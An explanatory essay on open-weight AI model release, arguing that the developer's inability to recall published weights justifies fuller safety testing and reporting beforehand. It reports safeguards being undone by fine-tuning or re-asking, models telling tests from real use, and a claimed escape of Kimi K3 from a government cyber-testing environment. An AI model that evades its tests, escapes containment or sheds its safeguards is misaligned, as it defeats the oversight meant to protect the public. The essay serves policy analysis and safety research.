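# Irreversible weight release as a reason for heavier safety reporting before release

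## What a developer can and cannot change after a model is released

Some developers of large AI models keep them on their own computers and let people use them through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Others publish the model as files that anyone can download and run. A developer can correct, restrict or switch off a model it hosts, but it can't do this to copies of a published model that other people hold. Some researchers and developers conclude that a company should therefore test a model more thoroughly, and report the results more fully, before publishing its files than before hosting it. The question has become more pressing as downloadable models have come closer to hosted ones in capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, put them less than a year behind the best hosted models on prominent benchmarks.

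### Weights and who holds them

The files hold the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn a prompt into an answer. The larger of the two models that OpenAI published in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights in a file of roughly 61 gigabytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It fits on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory.

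Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on new examples. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, notes that fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are public. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. "Open source" is a stricter term that most downloadable models don't meet. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without their training code. A developer loses control of a model by publishing the weights alone, so whether the model is also open source makes no difference to control after release.

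Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, but the altered version stays on the company's servers, where the company can still delete it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats the public release of the weights as the important dividing point. Until then, a developer can still update the model's filters, revoke access, monitor its use or shut it down, but after the release the developer can do none of these things.

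### Which protections travel with a copy

Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, so every copy includes them. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training text, then trained the models to refuse a wide range of harmful requests. System-level safeguards, such as filters that screen prompts and answers, monitoring for abuse, and account bans, are part of the hosted service, so a person who downloads the weights doesn't get them. OpenAI warned businesses in the gpt-oss model card that they might have to build their own replacements for the protections in its hosted products.

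*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after the weights are released. However, people can often undo safety training with a little further training. The framework also rates the filtering of training data highly, because nobody can switch on an ability that the model never learned.

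The table below covers the main controls. Most come from the lists in Tse and colleagues' framework and in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes keeping the most capable systems closed.

| Control | Model hosted by its developer | Copies of published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw | The fix reaches every user at once | The developer can publish a fixed version; old copies stay as they are until their holders replace them |
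| Rolling back to an earlier version | The developer swaps the version it serves | No effect on copies |
| Filters on prompts and answers | The developer runs them and can tighten them at any time | They work only if the person running the copy installs them and leaves them on |
| Monitoring use | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing of private use |
| Banning accounts | The developer can block a user | A downloaded copy needs no account |
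| Rate limits | The developer caps the volume of requests | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can delete its download page; existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | Present, and the developer can renew it | Present in each copy, but the holder can try to train it away |

A developer with the powers in the middle column may still fail to stop misuse. People get around the refusals of closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that technical interventions on hosted models can be ineffective, or expensive when traffic is heavy. Tse and colleagues add that a hosting company has only a limited view of how its customers use the answers.

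The right-hand column also needs a qualification, because many people use open-weight models through a third company that runs the model for them, and that company has every power in the middle column over its own customers. The original developer can no longer make that company use those powers, or apply them to people who run the model at home. The developer can still ship a filter with the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such add-ons as trivial to disable but useful against accidents and unsophisticated users.

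### What exactly cannot be undone

After release, a developer can take down its own download page and ask platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, to remove other people's uploads, so "irreversible" is slightly too strong if it suggests that the developer can do nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these removals as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but not for a motivated person who can find a stored or reposted copy. The UK AI Security Institute suggests also offering a safer replacement, so that the withdrawn model goes out of date sooner.

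How much a takedown achieves depends on how the weights spread and how big they are. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so there was no central page whose removal would have stopped the copying. Larger models are harder to run privately. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, needed at least eight top-end processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Someone running a model of that size is more likely to rent space in a commercial data centre, where NTIA observes that legal requests have a better chance of working. Such requests are very unlikely to stop someone from running a model that fits on a laptop.

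Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot alter, disable or recall their copies, and nobody is obliged to install an update. If a hundred products run on one open-weight model with a security hole, a repaired version fixes only the products whose makers choose to switch to it.

The permanence of released weights is also one of their attractions. A local copy will not change or disappear without notice, as a hosted model can, and that matters to anyone who has built something on the model or wants to repeat an experiment.

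The two choices are not symmetrical. A developer can open a closed model whenever it likes, but it cannot close an open one. Waiting costs the public some months of use and study. Publishing costs the developer the option of changing its mind. (Closed weights can also escape through theft or a leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.)

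### Safety reports and safety frameworks

Developers report what they know about a model's risks in two kinds of document that are easy to confuse. One is the safety report, which gives the results of a single model's risk tests and describes its safeguards. Depending on the company, it is called a model card, system card or technical report. The gpt-oss model card is a fairly full example. It begins with the architecture, training and benchmark scores, then covers ordinary safety behaviour, such as how often the models refuse forbidden requests, resist trick prompts and make things up. Its longest safety chapter covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI research, and an appendix lists which of the outside experts' recommendations OpenAI followed and which it did not. OpenAI said it used "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build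 the systems around these models.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy for all its most capable models. It names the dangerous abilities the company tests for and sets capability thresholds, the levels at which extra safeguards become necessary or release has to wait. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology in OpenAI's framework if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before deploying the model. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025, although twenty had promised to. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions under which the company would halt a deployment.

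The documents also appear at different times. A company has a framework before any particular model exists and revises it occasionally. The tests it calls for typically take place during training, before deployment and afterwards. The safety report usually comes out with the model, as Zhang notes. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as deployment, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

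### GPT-2, GPT-3 and OpenAI's change of method

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version with 124 million weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam.

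OpenAI then used what it called staged release, publishing a family of models from small to large with a pause after each. It released a version with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) described the pauses as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Each release was as permanent as any other publication of weights, but OpenAI could still decide whether and when to release the next one. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could still change its plan for the largest model.

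Neither happened, and OpenAI released the full model nine months after the announcement. By then the partners had produced some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to generate extremist propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", conceded that it could not be aware of every threat, and published a model card with the weights.

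It's hard to say how much the delay achieved, but it probably allowed some months of study and not much more. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other organisations had released larger models by the time the full version appeared.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for research, the models were too big for most people to run, and the company could not predict how people would use the model. With an open release, it wrote, "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". At first only approved customers could use the API, and each application had to pass a review before going live. OpenAI also said it would cut off uses such as harassment and spam. The safe choice was also the profitable one, which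 is a reason to be careful about OpenAI's motives, but its point about adjusting access is true whatever those motives were.

In a March 2024 response to NTIA's request for comments on open weights, OpenAI (2024) said it had recently worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt hackers working for foreign states, who had been using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to support their operations. The company argued that this would have been impossible with public weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without ever coming into contact with OpenAI. The case is good evidence that account bans and monitoring have some effect, but weaker evidence of how much harm they prevented, since a banned group can move to another model.

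The same comment makes two points that shaped OpenAI's later practice. First, tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify it, including by fine-tuning. Second, developers of such models may be unable to rely on system-level safeguards, because a user with the weights can often remove them. OpenAI thought that any model costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build should have a risk assessment, however the developer planned to release it, and that cheap models should not need one. It also judged that the loss of system-level safeguards had "limited consequences" for the time being, because even its best models did not rate as especially risky.

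OpenAI continued to publish the weights of some specialised models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper, but kept its main language models closed for several more years. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. In August, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI warned in their model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

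## The argument from irreversible release to fuller reporting beforehand

The permanence of published weights doesn't by itself settle how much a developer should test or report. Ordinary software is nearly as hard to recall, since anyone can keep an old copy, yet few people demand a long safety report before each new version. The argument for fuller analysis before release needs several more steps, some stronger than others.

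Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early and influential version of the case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that some near-future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers should look for other ways to share them. When they wrote, according to *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), no open-weight model came close to the most capable models. So the argument concerned models that nobody had released yet, which is no longer true.

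### From permanence to a heavier duty

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back.
2. The safeguards trained into those weights may not last once other people hold them.
3. So if someone later discovers a dangerous ability or a broken safeguard, the developer cannot fix it for everyone.
4. So the developer has to do, before release, the analysis that the developer of a closed model could finish afterwards.

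The first step is close to plain fact, but the claim about safeguards is empirical. A little further training can often undo a model's safety training, and Tse and colleagues note that an attacker can prompt the model to write the harmful examples needed for this, rather than collecting them. Most people who download a model will never try to remove its safeguards, but one capable team can do it and upload the result for everyone else. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Some models may have few safeguards to remove. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

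The third step also depends on an assumption that people tend to leave unstated, that something important remains to be discovered after release. If tests before release found everything, it wouldn't matter that the developer couldn't act later. There are good reasons to think they don't. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. That month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues add that the most capable models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence.

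Safety findings can also appear too late to influence the decision to publish a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced that it would publish the weights of its large model Kimi K3 at the end of July 2026. A week later, on 7 August, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported a claim by Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity firm, that the model had broken out of a British government environment for cyber testing.

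Weak tests make the analysis before release more important, because an open-weight developer gets no second try, but they also make that analysis less effective. For someone who thinks current tests are nearly worthless, the natural conclusion is that developers should keep the most capable models closed, or open them very slowly, rather than run more tests.

The fourth step also mixes two claims. The first is that developers should do the same analysis earlier, which follows from the permanence of release. The second is that they should do a different analysis, one that covers what people could turn the model into. This follows from the fact that people can alter the weights, and it would hold even if the developer could recall every copy, since somebody could do harm with an altered copy before the recall. A developer could accept one claim and reject the other. A company that ran its ordinary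 tests early, without ever trying to remove the safeguards, would satisfy only the first.

### The economics of choices that can't be undone

Economists worked out the general form of the timing claim in 1974 while studying land development. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop a wild area if it can never restore the area and expects to learn more about its value later. Claude Henry studied the same kind of problem that year. They found that a person who weighs only today's best estimates of cost and benefit will choose the irreversible option too often. Leaving the land wild has an additional value, because the owner stays free to act on whatever he learns. Economists call this the option value, or quasi-option value, of waiting, and it exists even for a decision-maker who is neutral about risk.

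Publishing weights fits the pattern fairly well, because a developer that holds them back for a while expects to learn more about the model.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous capability which its developer has not noticed. If it does, and people keep their access to it, the total harm will be 1,000, in whatever unit one likes. The developer of a closed model notices trouble and withdraws the model after a tenth of the harm has happened. The developer of an open-weight model notices too, but can't withdraw anything. Now add a test before release that catches the capability 80% of the time, and assume that a developer who gets a bad result holds the model back. The harm that the test prevents, on average, is

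chance of the capability × harm before anyone can stop it × chance that the test catches it.

| Illustrative figures | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the capability is there and nobody tests | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm without the test | 5 | 50 |
| Expected harm that the test prevents | 4 | 40 |
| The same, if 90% of the harm would happen anyway through existing models | 0.4 | 4 |

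The same test is worth ten times as much to the open-weight developer. In the last row both figures fall tenfold, so the ratio between them stays at ten. The marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow, therefore changes how much testing is worth doing, and irreversibility changes how much more of it an open-weight developer should do. A test that costs 10 is worth running only on the open-weight model in the third row and on neither model in the fourth. A test that costs 2 is worth running on both models in the third row, but only on the open-weight one in the fourth.

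The factor of ten comes entirely from the assumption that the closed developer stops the harm after a tenth of it has occurred. If the developer notices only after half the harm, the test prevents 20 for the closed model and 40 for the open one. If it never notices, the two figures are equal. The open-weight figure is also a little too high, since takedowns and new defences would stop some of the harm. Nobody has good measurements of either quantity for real models, so the example supports the claim that the test prevents more harm for the open model, but it can't support any particular multiple.

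The same numbers show the option value. Say that publishing the weights is worth 60 to the public beyond what the hosted version offers. Publishing at once then passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because 60 minus an expected harm of 50 leaves 10. But the developer could host the model for six months first. Suppose that the delay loses 5 of the 60 and that hosting is certain to reveal the dangerous capability if there is one. Then 95% of the time the developer publishes and the public gets 55, and 5% of the time it withdraws the model after a harm of 100. The expected value of waiting is about 47, compared with 10 for publishing at once. Waiting remains the better choice as long as hosting has more than about a 12% chance of revealing the capability.

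The argument for waiting holds only if the developer learns something in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That is only partly true of AI models, because some flaws may be found only once many outsiders can study the weights, and delaying release will not reveal those. The argument also requires that the developer be willing to change its plans. If it will publish the weights on the planned date whatever it finds, neither the test nor the six months of hosting is worth anything.

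### Testing, writing down and publishing early

"Fuller reporting beforehand" can mean a duty to test before release, to write down the results before release, or to publish them early enough for outsiders to object. Irreversibility doesn't support these three duties equally.

The irreversibility of release most directly supports testing beforehand. A developer that finishes a test after publishing the weights can still use the result to warn people or improve its next model, but it can no longer withhold or change the released one. For example, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) covered the company's announcement on 24 October that it had reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it still planned to publish. If Moonshot had made this change after publication, it could only have offered the weaker model alongside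 the stronger one people already had.

The case for writing things down is less direct, since a small team could in principle test a model and make a sensible decision without any document. But the people who decide are often not the people who tested, and a written record makes it harder to forget an awkward result near a launch date. These reasons apply to closed models too. Another applies especially to open weights, because whoever downloads the model takes over the job of protecting its users and needs to know on the first day what the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. Customers of a hosted model depend less on the document because the host can tighten its filters for them. Tse and colleagues therefore want detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data to be published with the weights. However, a duty to publish at release gives outsiders no time to object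 beforehand.

Irreversibility is a reason to publish the safety report before release. If an outside expert finds a mistake in the report a week after launch, a closed developer can still restrict the model, but a developer that has released the weights can do very little. Developers also have a commercial interest in not finding problems, so outside review is more useful while the developer can still act on it.

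Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in 2026 shows how outside testing can partly come before the irreversible step of publishing weights. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service first. On 23 July, about a week before the weights were due, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). (CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency.) AISI planned to include Kimi K3 in its usual comparison of open and closed models after the weights came out.

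Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November, eleven days later. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account of how it reduced the model's hacking ability unusually frank, but noted that it appeared in a launch post and not in a technical report, and that nobody outside could check the company's figures until the weights arrived. The last claim is slightly too strong, because people could already use the model through Moonshot's apps and API. But testers who only have the hosted version can't find out what further training would bring back, which is the main thing to test in a model whose maker has deliberately reduced an ability.

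The early look doesn't have to be public, because a government institute or a contracted auditor with full access to the weights could raise the same objections under a confidentiality agreement. Tse and colleagues ask for audits of this kind. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to show the evidence to someone independent, with the skills to object, while the developer can still act on it. Publishing the whole report weeks before release is one way to do that, but a detailed account of how testers removed a model's safeguards is also useful to people who want to remove them.

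### What proponents want in the report

The most common request is for test results with the safeguards removed. Worst-case testing means taking them off, training the model further for a harmful task and then measuring what it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues explain that sending a model prompts and scoring its answers only gives a lower bound on how dangerous it could become, since others may modify it. Besides fine-tuning, they suggest testing the effects of editing the weights directly, merging the model with another, training a second model on its answers, and compressing it. They also want developers to consider the range of altered versions that people might make. The developer of a closed model mostly has one system to assess.

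They also ask for a comparison with models and tools that people can already use. Without one, a high score on a test of biology knowledge means little, because a rival's free model may score just as high.

A lower capability threshold, or a wider safety margin, is the request that would change most decisions. A safety framework written for hosted models sets its thresholds on the assumption that filters, monitoring and bans will absorb some of the risk. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a given threshold at a lower level of ability. They judge where the line falls from the setting in which people will use the model, the range of people who might misuse it, the ability that a skilled group could extract from it, and society's resilience, meaning how well it can withstand the harm. A model crosses the line when the first three together outpace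 what society can absorb. So the same model could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable two years later, if laboratories that make DNA to order have started screening their orders in the meantime. (It could go the other way as well.)

The advice from Tse and colleagues to lower the threshold is sensible but vague. They ask for a holistic judgement and don't give a number for how much lower the threshold should be, so two developers could follow the advice and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Developers could also count the same danger twice. Part of the reason for a lower threshold is that people can make the released model more capable. A developer that has already done thorough worst-case testing has measured this directly, and should lower the threshold only for the remaining risks, chiefly that nobody can monitor or ban the users.

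Finally, they want developers to report how unsure they are that the safeguards will last. The estimate of remaining risk for an open-weight model depends largely on whether its safety training will last, and the methods for testing this can make the training seem more durable than it is. Tse and colleagues conclude that these estimates are more uncertain than those for hosted models, and that developers should reflect this in how they report and use them. In the worked example, developers would report the expected harm of 50 as a range and explain what would put it at either end.

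Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four criteria for evaluating open-weight models in proportion to their distinct risks, then reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none. The count doesn't measure how much risk the missing evaluations would have uncovered, and some of the models may have been too weak for the omissions to matter much, though proponents of fuller reporting could read it as proof that voluntary practice has failed.

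In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose using the evidence to choose among several kinds of release. Most models would stay open. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly help science would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked, much as UK Biobank and other large medical databases control access to their records. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where they can run experiments without receiving a copy of the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers. Tse and colleagues have a similar scheme with green, yellow and red zones, in which yellow leads to staged or restricted release and red to suspension. Both schemes make good use of the option value, because the developer can learn from each narrower step before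 taking the one it can't reverse. They also depend on every recipient keeping the weights safe, since a single leak from a vetted laboratory would make the weights public.

### How much a release adds

The most serious reply accepts the points above about permanence but questions how much they matter. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argues that analysts should assess marginal risk. Under its framework, an analyst identifies a specific threat, examines existing defences against it, works out what the open model adds, and states the uncertainties. The paper applies this framework to seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, hacking, disinformation, phishing and voice cloning, and finds that existing studies rarely assessed marginal risk rigorously.

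According to Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues counted irreversibility among five properties that set open models apart: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw access, and its inability to monitor use. The last two are the core of the argument for fuller reporting, while the first three are mostly reasons to publish the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the expert review, described a high-level consensus by January 2025 that people should judge the risks of openness in marginal terms. OpenAI used the same idea when it released gpt-oss.

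The marginal-risk reply corresponds to the last row of the table in the worked example. If a model adds little risk, a test may not be worth running, but that alone doesn't show that an open-weight developer needs no more testing than a closed one, because the ratio stays the same. A developer can't know that its model adds little risk until it has compared the model with others, so anyone who relies on marginal risk has in effect accepted one item on the proponents' list.

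The harder problem is deciding what to compare the model with. Zhang notes that these comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Suppose an open-weight model matches what a closed model could do half a year earlier. Compared with that closed model, it adds no new ability, but it does add unsupervised access to an old one, because the closed model came with monitoring and account bans and the open one doesn't. Compared with last month's best open-weight model, it may add a little of both. In the worked example, either of two figures could be a reasonable estimate for the same release. The test on the open-weight model prevents 20 if half the harm would happen anyway through closed models, and 4 if 90% would happen anyway through other open-weight models.

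This is why the lag between open and closed models matters in the dispute. AISI measured the lag for hacking in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for technically minded novices to problems for experts. It also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these had about 20 machines, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, and about as well on the networks as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

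Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found an average lag of about four months in general capability since January 2026. The two estimates are fairly close, given that Epoch's combines many benchmarks and the other covers only hacking.

Models only a few months apart can differ widely in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, and AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in the British and American tests, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

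A supporter of openness can point to the 32.2% and say that the release adds little to what attackers could already do with better models. A supporter of heavier reporting can answer that attackers can't freely use the better ones. Both have a point, and the disagreement is about how well closed models keep criminals out. AISI put the cost of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $85 for either of the Claude models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far than the others on the main network, so these prices aren't directly comparable, but a cheap model that an attacker can run a thousand times may add risk even when a single run does nothing new. Open-weight models can already do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks before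 users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

The lag also supplies a defence of open release that doesn't depend on the model being harmless. AISI describes it as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before the same abilities become available without safeguards. A developer could take account of this in its report by saying which defences are already in place against what its model can do. The shorter the lag, the less of this it can claim. (The lag is also not a law of nature. An open-weight developer that caught up with the frontier would have no earlier closed model to compare with, and Tse and colleagues ask for the most intensive testing if a release ever goes beyond it.)

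Another difficulty with judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases can accumulate without any developer having to answer for the total. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% over the one before will raise it by about 63% altogether, though no single release looks reckless. Tse and colleagues warn of this and ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated trend has shifted the right threshold for release. A simple way to track the trend would be to report two comparisons, one with the best model already available and one with a fixed reference, such as the models available two years earlier. However, no single company controls the trend, and each can truthfully say that a competitor would have published something similar, so an individual report can record the problem but do little to solve it.

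### What waiting costs, and who pays

Analysis before release delays access to the weights, including for safety researchers. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings needed access to the weights. Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except send them prompts. Delaying release therefore delays some of the outside work that would show whether the model is safe. The 2026 Singapore document also raises the concern that keeping certain models closed could significantly hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

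False alarms also count against testing. Suppose the test in the worked example wrongly flags one harmless model in ten. Then about 9.5% of all releases are needlessly delayed. The test on the open-weight model prevents 40 units of harm, so it is still worth running as long as a needless delay does less than about 420 units of harm. If 90% of the harm would happen anyway, the limit drops to about 42. Delay can therefore outweigh the benefit of testing much more easily when a model adds little to the harm that would happen anyway.

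The delay can be short, because a developer can run most of its tests while the model is still in training or while it hosts the model, as Moonshot did. Users get most of the ordinary benefits from the hosted version in the meantime. But open-weight developers compete on how recent their models are. Those models trail the frontier by four months on average, so adding three months of testing at the end would typically put a model seven months behind.

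Small developers have a stronger complaint because worst-case testing is expensive. The tester has to train the model again, perhaps in several ways, and needs specialists in biology or hacking to judge the results. Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count the computing cost of tampering attacks among the main obstacles to evaluating open models on a large scale. A university group that publishes a modest language model for Welsh or Yoruba can't afford this testing, which would bring little benefit anyway.

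Most proponents don't ask for heavier reporting on every open-weight release. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous areas, and want only simplified evaluation for releases well below it. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were around 400 times the size of others, and warned against treating them all alike. A cost threshold, like the one OpenAI suggested in 2024, is easy to check, but it will miss cheap models that turn out to be capable.

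*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* takes the EU law principle that regulators must match their actions to their aims and applies it to the testing of AI models. *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a notice from Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the paper, describes a three-step test for deciding whether an evaluation justifies its burden. That burden includes computing, staff effort and disruption to a planned release. Irreversibility would enter such a test on the benefit side, as it does in the worked example, by raising the harm that an early discovery prevents. For a weak model, that harm would still be very small even if irreversibility made it ten times larger.

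Applying heavier duties only to those who publish weights is unfair in one respect, because a mid-sized company near the frontier can escape them by keeping its model closed. This would penalise companies that let outsiders inspect their work and reward those that don't, though some would see the incentive to stay closed as the right one. It would also leave the open-weight field to the largest firms, which can afford the testing. That effect would be weaker if government institutes ran the expensive tests for smaller developers.

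### Harm from closed models that can't be undone either

A developer can withdraw access to a closed model but can't undo harm already done with it, so closed release is less reversible than the argument so far has assumed. If someone uses a hosted model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer can ban the account, but the patients' records will still be gone. The Straits Times linked the Kimi K3 episode to similar breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Once those breaches had happened, it made no difference to the owners of the affected systems whether the weights were public.

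This limits the argument without refuting it. In the worked example, the closed model does 100 units of harm before its developer withdraws it, and that harm is permanent too. The open and closed models differ in how much more harm follows. For harm that builds up over months, such as fraud or a steady stream of break-ins, a developer that watches its service closely can prevent most of it. For a single catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered virus, the advantage of a closed model depends on whether the developer notices the user before the event. If it doesn't, switching the model off afterwards helps very little, and the case for testing a closed model beforehand is nearly as strong as the case for testing an open one.

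A closed developer's advantage therefore depends on how well it monitors its service, and outsiders can do little to check this. Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast between open and closed release is less clear in practice, since customers can sometimes remove a hosted model's guardrails through the developer's own fine-tuning service. A developer that offers such a service without supervising it loses part of what makes closed release safer, and should run some of the same worst-case tests as an open-weight developer. Zhang wrote about open-weight models because they are the most severe case, but wants developers to profile likely attackers before any release, open or closed.

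According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious users may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models that are harder to find using the closed models alone. An open release can therefore weaken safeguards on services its developer doesn't run, and a comparison of only the released model's capabilities will leave out this risk.

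## Experiments on whether safeguards survive in downloaded models

The case for heavier reporting assumes that protections trained into a model's weights may not last once other people hold copies. Researchers have tested this since 2023, usually by training a copy further and recording how much extra training it takes before the protection fails. Refusals fail after little extra training. Keeping a subject out of the training data works much better, although the evidence comes from small models. A model that never learned a subject can also still use information a user gives it.

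### How little training it takes to undo refusals

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The developer then trains it on a far smaller set of examples to answer questions helpfully and refuse harmful requests. This second phase mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge and removes little of it.

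*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) showed that further training could make a model comply with dangerous requests, and that safety could suffer even when the new training examples looked harmless, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025).

Further training can weaken a downloaded model's safeguards by accident. A hospital might train a model on its discharge letters, weaken its refusals without noticing, and use it in a public chatbot. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that malicious users could then exploit the accidentally unlocked model. The developer's published refusal scores would describe the model as it was before the hospital trained it.

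### Safeguards built to resist tampering

Researchers then tried to build more tamper-resistant protections, which would survive when someone retrains or edits the weights. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, which simulates an attacker's further training while installing the protection, so that the finished weights can withstand it. Domenic Rosati and colleagues proposed RepNoise, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. Both methods were supposed to make harmful retraining slow and expensive.

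Later that year another team led by Qi tested the two methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Dombrowski and colleagues report that both were relatively brittle, and that small differences in the attacker's training settings could defeat supposedly tamper-resistant protections.

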